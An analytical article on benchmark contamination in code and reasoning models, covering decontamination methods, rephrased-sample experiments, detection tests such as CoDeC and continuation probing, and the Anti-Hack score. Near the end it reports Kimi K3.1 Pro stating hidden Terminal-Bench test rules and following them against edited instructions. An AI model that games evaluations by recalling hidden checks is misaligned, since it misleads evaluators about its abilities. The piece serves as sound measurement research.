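| Phind's Code Llama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| WizardCoder-34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 54.5 |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 | 43.1 |

Every model lost points. GPT-4 lost the most but still led Phind's model by 9 points and WizardCoder by almost 12. In their revised paper, Luo and colleagues wrote that WizardCoder was still significantly behind GPT-4.

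WizardCoder and Phind's model were level with ChatGPT or slightly behind it on HumanEval, but both were ahead on HumanEval+, which has extra tests. WizardCoder led by only two problems, and only with greedy decoding. With sampled answers, it fell 8 points behind ChatGPT, while Phind's model stayed ahead. WizardCoder's developers reported a sampled score of 71.5% on the original HumanEval, but Liu and colleagues measured 61.6% at the same temperature, 0.2.

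HumanEval+ can't show whether a model has seen the problems before, because it uses the same problems as HumanEval and only adds tests. A model that has memorised a correct solution will pass the added tests too.

### New problems from LeetCode

Colegrove's rerun went further by adding problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. He used two sets. LeetCodeSparks consists of 84 problems that Microsoft researchers had used to compare GPT-4 with people in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. LeetCode100 is a collection of recent problems, numbered between 2554 and 2818 on the site, which Colegrove put together as a test on material the models were less likely to have seen. These are the results, in percent, with the June versions of the two OpenAI models:

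| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Code Llama 34B | WizardCoder-34B | Phind 34B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 84.1 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 74.4 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 60.3 | 70.1 |
| LeetCodeSparks, easy | 61.2 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| LeetCodeSparks, medium | 31.7 | 22.0 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| LeetCodeSparks, hard | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LeetCode100, easy | 88.0 | 80.0 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 63.0 |
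| LeetCode100, medium | 21.0 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| LeetCode100, hard | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

GPT-4 beat WizardCoder in every comparison. Its 14.6-point lead on HumanEval is more than three standard errors, even without a paired test. The recent problems in LeetCode100 are the most relevant to Phind's worry about contamination. GPT-4 solved 88% of the easy ones, compared with WizardCoder's 68%, and more than twice as many of the medium ones. If GPT-4 had led on HumanEval only because it had memorised the answers, its lead should have disappeared on these problems.

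HumanEval was a less reliable guide to how WizardCoder compared with GPT-3.5. WizardCoder scored 8 points higher than GPT-3.5 on HumanEval but lower on the easy and medium problems of both LeetCode sets. The prompt may explain part of the HumanEval lead, since GPT-3.5 scored only 61.5% with emrgnt-cmplxty's modified prompt, while WizardLM and Liu and colleagues both measured around 73%. But even if the two models were tied on HumanEval, WizardCoder did clearly worse on LeetCode. Similarly, Phind's second version, released after the models in the August claim, came within 5 points of GPT-4 on HumanEval+ but trailed it by 25 on the easy problems of LeetCode100.

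Some of these percentages represent very few problems. Most of the LeetCodeSparks scores are consistent with a test set of 21 easy, 41 medium and 22 hard problems. If that is the split, GPT-4 solved about 29 of the 84, WizardCoder 14 and Code Llama 8. On the medium problems, WizardCoder scored 12.2% and Code Llama 2.4%, which would be five problems and one.

Still, fine-tuning helped on the problem sets where Code Llama could solve anything. WizardCoder scored 12.8 points higher than Code Llama on HumanEval, 12.1 higher on HumanEval+ and 15 higher on the easy problems of LeetCode100. Some of this gain may not be due to WizardLM's fine-tuning. The team started from the Python variant of Code Llama, which scored 4.9 points higher than the standard one in Meta's own tests, and Colegrove didn't specify in his table which variant he ran. If he ran the standard one, the fine-tuning may have added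 closer to 8 points on HumanEval. At least part of the gain was real, because the improvement on LeetCode problems is hard to attribute to selection on HumanEval.

On the easy and medium problems in both LeetCode sets, WizardCoder closed between a third and just under half of the gap between Code Llama and GPT-4. It closed a similar share on HumanEval, 47%. It closed none of the gap on the hard LeetCode problems, because neither it nor Code Llama solved any.

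## How are test problems removed from training data, and what gets through?

Before fine-tuning a model, developers usually search the training data for benchmark problems and delete what they find. How well this decontamination works depends on what counts as a match. Phind's search for exact 50-character matches, for example, could have missed a reworded HumanEval problem. Only people who have the training data can run such a search, so everyone else has to test the finished model.

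### Four ways to look for a copy

Take an invented problem in the style of HumanEval:

```
def count_above(numbers, limit):
    """Return how many of the numbers in the list are larger than the given limit."""
    count = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Now suppose the training data contains this exercise:

```
def hot_days(temps, cutoff):
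    """Count the days on which the temperature rose above the cutoff, given one reading per day."""
    days = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > cutoff:
            days += 1
    return days
```

A model that has learned the second function can write the first by changing the names.

The most common check looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for 13-word runs that also appeared in a test set. It cut out each shared run along with a 200-character window around it, and discarded leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters. The two functions share no run longer than three items, such as "= 0 for", so the exercise would stay in the training data.

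N-gram checks also flag harmless text. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the paper on Microsoft's small code model phi-1, reports a 13-gram check that linked four HumanEval problems to training exercises, all of them false alarms. In one pair, the problem and the exercise defined the frequency of an integer in the same words, but the tasks were different.

For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from all texts, picked three random 50-character passages from each test question and searched the training data for them. The two functions share at most seven characters in a row ("1return"), so this check would miss the exercise too. OpenAI acknowledged that the check can miss a copy that differs slightly from the original.

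OpenAI used this check to choose which test questions to leave out of a second score, not to clean the training data. GPT-4's 65.58% on HumanEval is such a score, covering only the "clean" questions that the check did not flag. But *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) warns, about a similar analysis, that the clean questions may not be a representative sample. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 answered 64% of the flagged questions correctly and 84% of the others. Memorisation cannot explain a lower score on flagged questions, so the two groups must differ in some other way, probably in difficulty. A similar difference could hide or exaggerate the effect of contamination on HumanEval.

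The third method uses embeddings. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the search flags any pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Whether it would catch the temperature exercise depends on the embedding model and the threshold. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that no single threshold worked for every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A threshold of 0.8 suited the algebra questions but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

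The fourth method compares syntax trees. A parser turns each program into a tree of its parts, such as a loop that contains a comparison, and the method compares these trees, ignoring names and comments. The two functions above have identical trees, so this method would catch the exercise. The phi-1 researchers found a real pair like this, in which a HumanEval problem asks for the two closest numbers in a list and one of their training exercises asks for the two closest holes on a line.

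Comparing syntax trees also misses a test problem when its solution is written differently. If the exercise's solution used `return sum(t > cutoff for t in temps)` instead of a loop, its tree would look quite different, though the task would be the same.

### Training on reworded test problems

Yang and colleagues tested how much a model gains from problems that get past an overlap check. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each test problem, checked the result for overlap with the original, and tried again if the check flagged it. For HumanEval, they changed the names, coding style and implementation but kept the meaning. They also translated the problems into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. Then they fine-tuned two sizes of Code Llama on the results. The models became known as Llama-rephraser. These are their HumanEval scores, in percent:

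| Extra training data | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| The test problems themselves | 100 | 100 |
| Reworded in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Translated into all five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

After training on reworded Python test problems, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 14 points above the 67.0% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, and within a point of the 82% that the WizardLM team cited for the paid version of GPT-4 in August 2023. The rewording added 45 points to the larger model's score and 35 to the smaller one's. Training on C translations of the problems still added 12 points on the Python test. Training on reworded problems also raised Llama 2 13B from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems.

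This experiment is a worst case because the researchers deliberately covered the entire benchmark. Accidental contamination usually affects only some of the problems and mixes them with much other data. The experiment proves that training data can pass an overlap check and still hugely inflate a score, but it doesn't show how inflated ordinary models' scores are.

### A language model as the judge

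Yang and colleagues proposed a detection method with two steps, the LLM decontaminator:

1. For each test problem, use embeddings to find the *k* most similar training examples.
2. Show each of these pairs to a strong model such as GPT-4, and ask whether the training example is a reworded version of the test problem.

The first step reduces the number of pairs GPT-4 has to judge. Comparing HumanEval's 164 problems with every example in a set of 20,000 would mean judging more than three million pairs, but with *k* = 1, GPT-4 judges only 164. The filter that Luo and colleagues describe for WizardCoder works the same way, with *k* = 5.

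To compare methods, the researchers assembled 200 pairs of problems for each test, half of them true rewordings and half random. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of rewordings a method finds with the share of the pairs it flags that are rewordings. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Exact copy | Reworded Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
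|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM decontaminator | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |
| Embeddings from a text-search model | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings from Code Llama | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| 10-gram overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The n-gram overlap scores are zero partly because the researchers kept rewording until the overlap check found nothing. The judge's near-perfect scores may also be too optimistic, because random pairs are easy to reject, while real training data contains many exercises that merely resemble a test problem.

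Yang and colleagues ran the decontaminator on public datasets. It flagged reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of the benchmark, in CodeAlpaca, the set of 20,000 examples that WizardCoder's developers expanded into its training data. The figure was 7.9% for a public set of 78,300 Evol-Instruct examples and 15.9% for a sample of StarCoder's training data. StarCoder's developers had already removed files containing HumanEval's descriptions or solutions, according to a blog post about the work by Yang, Chiang and colleagues.

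If a model would have solved half of CodeAlpaca's 21 problems anyway, learning the rest from the training data would add about 6 points, as much as WizardCoder's lead over GPT-4's reported score. The true effect is probably smaller. The example that Yang and colleagues print asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*, a problem most code models could solve without having seen it.

### What happened when phi-1's developers removed similar exercises

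Phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it on filtered code and on textbooks written by a language model, and the resulting base model solved 29% of HumanEval. They then fine-tuned it on about 880,000 short Python exercises, also written by a language model, and its score rose to 50.6%. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters, scored 41.5% with a helpful prompt.

Overlap checks had found only false alarms, so the researchers tried a stricter test. They used embeddings and syntax trees together to find exercises similar to HumanEval problems, removed them and fine-tuned the model again. The mildest version removed 42,500 exercises, and the most severe removed 354,000, about 40% of the set. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, with problems grouped by whether the original exercises contained a close match.

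| Exercises removed | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 71 with a close match | 81.7 | 74.6 | 57.7 |
| 42,500 | 93 without | 26.9 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| 354,000 | 116 with a close match | 59.5 | 52.6 | 45.7 |
| 354,000 | 48 without | 29.2 | 27.1 | 31.2 |

Phi-1's score on all 164 problems stayed at 50.6% after the mildest removal and fell to 45.1% after the most severe. *Textbooks Are All You Need* concludes that phi-1 still beats StarCoder "by a large margin" and that contamination therefore doesn't explain its performance.

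After the most severe removal, phi-1 solved 74 problems and StarCoder 68, a difference of only about 0.7 standard errors if the results are independent. On problems without a close match in its exercises, the original phi-1 solved slightly fewer than StarCoder under both definitions of a close match, so its whole lead came from problems that resembled the exercises.

That doesn't prove phi-1 had memorised answers. StarCoder, which never saw these exercises, also did much better on the problems with a close match, so those problems must be easier or more typical. Removing 40% of the exercises also leaves phi-1 less to learn from, which could lower its score even without contamination.

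The removal may also have missed some copies. Yang and colleagues cite phi-1 as a case in which synthetic training data resembled test problems in ways that n-gram checks could not detect. The stricter search for phi-1 used embeddings and syntax trees, which can both miss an exercise that has the same underlying problem but a different story and solution.

The phi-1 researchers also had a separate team, without access to the exercises, write 50 unusual new problems. GPT-4 graded the solutions on their logic, giving phi-1 52% and StarCoder 51%. The researchers call phi-1's score "significantly higher", but a one-point difference on 50 problems could easily be due to chance. Phi-1 roughly matched a model twelve times its size on problems it could not have seen, which is impressive, but it no longer had the clear lead it had on HumanEval.

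### Duplicates in meaning

Yang and colleagues searched only samples of the largest datasets. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger search in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full, covering 1% of the pre-training data and all the data for later training stages. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach a model enough to solve a test problem, whatever their wording. They call training on these "soft contamination".

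The researchers used embeddings to find the closest training examples for each test problem, then had one of Google's Gemini models judge up to 100 of them from each of five datasets. A second Gemini model checked the pairs the first flagged. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site Codeforces.

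Those totals depend partly on how many pairs the judge checks, since even a low rate of false alarms adds up over hundreds of pairs. Counting only the closest match for each problem is more reliable, and by that count 90% of MBPP problems and 28% of Codeforces problems had a duplicate.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the usual checks on the confirmed duplicates. GPT-3's 13-gram method caught 6.1% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. GPT-4's 50-character method caught 6.5% and 0.3%. Together, all seven methods they tried caught 10.9% and 0.6%. Yet AI companies still rely on such methods. Nine technical reports on well-known models contain only one mention of a check based on meaning, for Google's Gemini 2.5, and it includes no details.

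Exact copies can get through too. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

The researchers also measured what duplicates do to a score. They split MBPP in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval. These are the results in percent, each with a standard error of 3 to 4 points:

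| Extra training data | Half with duplicates | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Reworded copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar examples that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies mainly raised scores on the copied problems. Reworded copies raised scores on both halves by similar amounts, but these gains of 7 to 9 points are less than two standard errors. The rise of nearly 12 points on HumanEval is slightly more than two standard errors.

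The HumanEval result doesn't fit the paper's title. The researchers define shallow generalisation as a gain on unseen problems from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks, and here the gain extended to a related benchmark. One possible reason is that Olmo 3 learned some Python from a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the reworded solutions with a comment on each line.

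The evidence for shallow generalisation comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that test reasoning. Training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the mysteries raised its accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, while its score on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles, so a moderate improvement would have been hard to detect.

### How the dose changes the effect

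All these experiments used high concentrations of contaminated data. To choose a more realistic level, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They then put four duplicates of each of 125 murder mysteries into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 13 to 17 points higher on these mysteries than versions trained on clean data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the set.

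This rate is realistic for short Python exercises, which are very common, but not for murder mysteries, since the Olmo 3 data contained no duplicates of those. CodeAlpaca's known contamination is also much lighter than the contamination in this experiment. One reworded copy in 20,000 examples is an eighth of the rate used here, and only about an eighth of HumanEval's problems had a copy.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models from scratch on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. Those trained with up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

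The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies would be a very large share of the training data, about 2% for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. But contamination was detectable with far fewer copies than it took to affect the scores. With just one copy in the training data, most models predicted the reference solutions better than the researchers projected they could with any amount of clean training.

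The gains came from memorising the text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell close to zero, the same level as the clean models. *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* (Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) showed with addition problems that rewording can also make a problem harder, but the added difficulty could hardly explain a fall from near-perfect scores to near zero.

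This result differs from Llama-rephraser, in which reworded problems helped a great deal, probably because the experiments differed in setup and model size. Yang and colleagues trained on the rewordings and tested on the originals, with models at least twenty times larger than those Schaeffer and colleagues used. Schaeffer and colleagues trained on the originals and tested on the rewordings, with models that could solve almost no competition problems they hadn't seen in training. A larger model can probably match two wordings of the same problem, while a very small one only reproduces the text it was trained on.

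Later training and sampling choices can weaken the effect of contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained on more fresh text, the test problems became a smaller share of the data and the models predicted their solutions less well. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems improved these predictions in models that had seen few copies of the test problems, but worsened them in models that had seen many. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. The drop was largest for long solutions, since one wrong token can keep a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised text.

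The researchers didn't test code, and their models are tiny by current standards. Still, the dilution effect suggests that a leaked problem matters more in a small fine-tuning set than in the trillions of tokens used for pre-training. But Spiesberger and colleagues expect the larger training sets of frontier models to contain more duplicates. If a developer cleans only the fine-tuning data of a small model, the frontier model may keep an advantage that nobody outside the company that trained it can measure.

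### Where practice ends and contamination begins

Nobody defends training on exact copies of test problems, but people disagree about training on exercises that resemble them. Yang and colleagues count rewordings as contamination, but leave open what to do when only the numbers and names change. They found such a case within GSM-8K, where a training question and a test question both ask for the combined ages of two people. The benchmark's creators published the training questions for people to train on.

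Spiesberger and colleagues define duplicates much more broadly. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any section of a string. They count an exercise that asks for the largest sum of any section of a list as a duplicate, because the same well-known algorithm solves both. By that standard, training on a good algorithms textbook would contaminate most programming benchmarks. Of the Codeforces duplicates they classified, 63% were of this kind, with the same algorithm but a different problem statement.

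The researchers accept the objection that developers may want to train on every common task, since a user who needs a working function doesn't care whether the model has practised a similar one. But they say developers should then state openly that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4 when it disclosed that it had trained the model on some of the GSM-8K and MATH training problems, and advised readers to treat the GSM-8K score as something between general ability and tuning for that benchmark.

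Much of the disagreement comes from using one score to support two different claims. If a developer claims only that a model writes short Python functions well, training on thousands of similar exercises is legitimate, as long as nobody derived them from the test problems. A claim that the model matches a frontier model at programming needs more evidence, because the frontier model can also do many things that the exercises don't cover. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance. If only the first score rises, the model has probably learned more about that benchmark than about the skill it is meant to test.

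## Can contamination be detected in a finished model?

Few developers of open models publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of contamination in the model's behaviour. With an open model, they can measure the probability it assigns to each token of any text, and make it continue generating past the point where it would normally stop. Companies that sell access to a frontier model often return only the finished text. Outsiders can therefore examine the small open model in a comparison much more closely than the frontier model.

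### Low loss and half-shown problems

The simplest check measures the model's loss on a test problem. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. An average loss of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% per token, and a loss of 0.7 to about 50%. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss on a test problem may mean the model has seen it.

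A low loss may also mean that the text is easy to predict. Any code model gives a high probability to a line like `for x in numbers:`, whether or not it was trained on that particular function. Two refinements are meant to correct for this. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, because a text from the training data should contain few tokens with very low probability. The zlib ratio compares the loss with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

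Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues tested these methods on 13 models with known training data in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025). For each model, they scored collections of text from its training data and collections published later. They calculated the chance that a random collection from the training data scored as more contaminated than a random unseen one. A perfect method would reach 100%, and guessing would give 50%. Plain loss reached 75.7%, Min-K% 78.5% and the zlib ratio 89.6%.

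Another test shows the model part of a problem and checks whether it can write the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, showed models the first 80% of each question, because models given less started answering the question instead of completing it. They tried the test on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had deliberately trained on half of several benchmarks. On the same kind of measure, applied to single questions, the test scored 56% at telling seen questions from unseen ones, barely better than guessing.

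A model can complete a benchmark problem well without having been trained on it, because the visible part of the problem limits what can follow. Given the name `has_close_elements`, a list of numbers and a threshold, a model could produce something close to HumanEval's description even if that description wasn't in its training data.

### Adding another example from the same benchmark

Zawalski and colleagues propose a method called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. It has four steps:

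1. Measure the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of one example from the benchmark.
2. Put another random example from the same benchmark in front of it, and measure the first example's tokens again.
3. Subtract the first result from the second.
4. Repeat for the other examples. The score is the percentage of examples for which the difference is negative, meaning that the extra example made the model less confident.

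If a model hasn't trained on a benchmark, it can learn the style and format from the extra example, so its confidence usually rises. A model that trained on the benchmark has already learned the style, and one memorised text can disrupt its recall of another. Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, had not trained on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems. Placing a question about ball-game tickets before one about class sizes made most tokens of the second question more probable. Placing one physics abstract from the model's training data before another made nearly all the tokens of the second abstract less probable.

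CoDeC separated seen from unseen collections almost perfectly, scoring 99.9% on the measure above. It gives a stable result with as few as 100 examples, so it can work on a benchmark as small as HumanEval. Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign, one below 60% as no evidence of contamination, and anything between as ambiguous.

The paper also acknowledges innocent explanations for a high score. In a very varied benchmark, a random second example may have little to do with the first and act as noise. A mixture of four unrelated sources scored around 50%, although each scored below 20% alone. Heavy tuning for chat can also make the test unreliable. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because it tended to end the text and switch to a conversation.

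The main difficulty with using CoDeC on small fine-tuned models is that it responds to familiarity with a type of problem as well as with specific problems. After the researchers fine-tuned Pythia on part of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its contamination score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC is therefore hard to evade, because training on reworded questions raises the score too. But a model tuned on thousands of HumanEval-style exercises could also get a high score even if none of them came from HumanEval, so the score may reflect benchmaxxing (training toward a benchmark) rather than benchleaking (training on its questions).

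A model's results on a benchmark's training and test questions can differ. Qwen 2.5 scored 100% on GSM-8K's training questions but 27% on its test questions. Its developers had deliberately used the training questions and removed training examples that overlapped heavily with the test.

Model size also affects the CoDeC score. A 4-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron family scored high on several benchmarks, while a 253-billion-parameter one stayed below 20% on all of them. The two had different training data, but Zawalski and colleagues think larger models also rely less on memorised patterns. A small model that scores higher than a frontier-sized one has therefore not necessarily seen more test problems, and comparing it with models of similar size is more informative.

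### Letting the model write past its answer

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a test whose positive results are much harder to explain without contamination. Base models usually need a few solved examples to show them the format of an answer. For HumanEval, the researchers gave each base model three solved problems and then a fourth to solve. They turned off the rules that normally end the output, so the model kept writing after its answer. A base model naturally continues with more problems in the same style, so the researchers checked whether these were other HumanEval problems that were not in the input.

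After answering HumanEval problem 66, Baidu's base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its full description and the benchmark's reference solution. Its copy of problem 67 included the original's misspelling "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced problem 67 with the same misspelling.

A problem counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete function signature, description and reference solution exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing. Paraphrases, solutions with renamed variables, and different programs that work equally well don't count. The researchers sampled four outputs for each HumanEval problem and counted each leaked problem once.

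These are the results for HumanEval and for HumanEval+, the version with extra tests, in percent:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | HumanEval+ leaked | HumanEval+ descriptions recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 6.1 | 98.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 7.9 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, and the models recited their descriptions about as often (last column). So few counted as leaked because a match also requires the reference solution, and the developers of HumanEval+ had rewritten the solutions. A model that recites a problem with HumanEval's original solution therefore counts as leaking HumanEval but not HumanEval+. The low figures in the third column suggest that the models trained on the original benchmark, so they don't show that HumanEval+ is a clean test for these models.

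A complete match is strong evidence that the benchmark was in the training data, and reciting problems in their official order suggests that the model was trained on the whole file. The file may have been included by accident, since copies of HumanEval are common on GitHub. A model may also have learned from reworded problems that it never recites word for word, so a leakage rate of zero doesn't show that its training data were clean.

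Even exact matches are weak evidence of contamination for WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks in the study. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models appeared to leak 12% to 15% of the benchmark.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

To estimate how much a score depends on leaked problems, the researchers define an Anti-Hack score. They take an ordinary benchmark run, mark every leaked problem as wrong and keep the total number of problems the same:

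Anti-Hack score = (sum of the scores on problems that did not leak) / (number of all problems)

The table shows the effect on HumanEval and on the average over all 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval, Anti-Hack | Average | Average, Anti-Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 100.0 | 3.7 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 98.8 | 25.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 88.7 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
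| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last in average score, and Hy3 rose from third to first. HumanEval, GSM-8K and the science quiz OpenBookQA accounted for about 13 of the 17 points that ERNIE lost. The losses of the two cleanest models are slightly exaggerated, because more than a third of each comes from the unreliable WinoGrande matches.

The Anti-Hack score is a very conservative lower bound on what a model could do without recalling the leaked problems, because many HumanEval problems are easy and a model that has memorised one might have solved it anyway. Hy3 solved 89% of the benchmark with little sign of leakage, so ERNIE could probably solve far more than 3.7% without recall.

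The Anti-Hack score also cannot exceed the share of problems that did not count as leaked. With 96.3% of the HumanEval problems leaked, ERNIE could score at most 3.7%, which it did by solving all six remaining problems. MiMo solved about 98% of its 43 remaining problems. The two models' Anti-Hack scores on HumanEval therefore reflect little besides their leakage rates.

Scoring ERNIE only on its six remaining problems would be too generous, because it had also recited the descriptions of three of them, though not the exact reference solutions. The Anti-Hack score gives full credit for solving contaminated problems that the test misses, so it is a lower bound only with respect to the leaks the test detects. ERNIE's true HumanEval ability could lie almost anywhere between its two scores.

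The ranking can depend on the matching rule. On HumanEval+, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 78.7%, the highest of the four models, if a problem counts as leaked only when the model reproduces the reference solution. If reciting the problem description is enough, the score is 1.2%, the lowest. On MBPP, where only 9.2% of ERNIE's problems leaked, ERNIE still leads after the adjustment, with 83.6% against 77.0% for MiMo. The reversal in the average is a good reason not to trust ERNIE's lead, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest model.

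### Contamination inherited from a base model

A model fine-tuned from one of these base models can inherit the leaked problems. Suppose a small team starts from a base model like ERNIE, removes every trace of HumanEval from its own data and reports a score of 98%. The team could truthfully say that it decontaminated its data, but the score could still come largely from recall of the leaked problems.

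Further training on clean data doesn't necessarily remove the effect of contamination. Wang and colleagues contaminated a model during fine-tuning, then trained it for four more passes on clean data. Its average score on the affected benchmarks rose from 47.2% to 47.5%. Contamination from pre-training may fade more easily, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that fresh text could dilute it.

Publishing the base model's score on the same benchmark would help, because a high score after fine-tuning is no evidence for the fine-tuning method if the base model already solves nearly every problem. But a low base score doesn't rule out contamination, since the base model may have memorised answers that it gives in the right format only after fine-tuning. Running the continuation test on the base model before choosing it is safer. The test also suits base models better, because a model tuned for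 chat may not continue with more problems.

### Rules that appear only in hidden tests

Agent benchmarks allow a different check, because their hidden tests sometimes require details that the instructions leave out. If a model's output presents such a detail as if it were in the instructions, the detail may have come from training.

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported this behaviour in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2026, according to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Moonshot AI's page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the Qwen model in the *GVS5H* claim. K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules from Terminal-Bench in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

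The benchleaking researchers repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. In the first, each model worked on the tasks normally, and a language model judged whether the model being tested stated hidden rules that it could not have read in its instructions or tool output. In the second, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions. The table gives the number of tasks with at least one apparent hidden rule.

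| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't limit how high or low each voice may sing, but K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices. In another task, about measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction but rejected it because of a prohibition it wrongly attributed to its instructions. Its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

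Some of these cases may be good guesses. Music textbooks give typical ranges for each voice, so a model could know them without having seen the test. The automatic judge can also make mistakes, and each model tried each task only once. But these explanations should apply to Kimi K3 too, and it produced far fewer such cases. Even in normal solving, where the counts are small, a split of nine tasks to one would occur only about 2% of the time if the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules.

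*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further post-training, so the difference probably arose there. K3.1 Pro may have been trained on the hidden tests, or reinforcement learning on the same tasks may have rewarded it for following their rules. These results do not show how common such recall is among small models.

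### How later training hides the traces

Wang and colleagues tested whether a developer could contaminate a model without getting caught. They studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They added a random half of the questions from each of six maths and science benchmarks to the training data. They then applied ten detection methods, each of which should score the seen and unseen halves differently. The unseen half makes a good comparison because its questions should be about as difficult as the seen ones.

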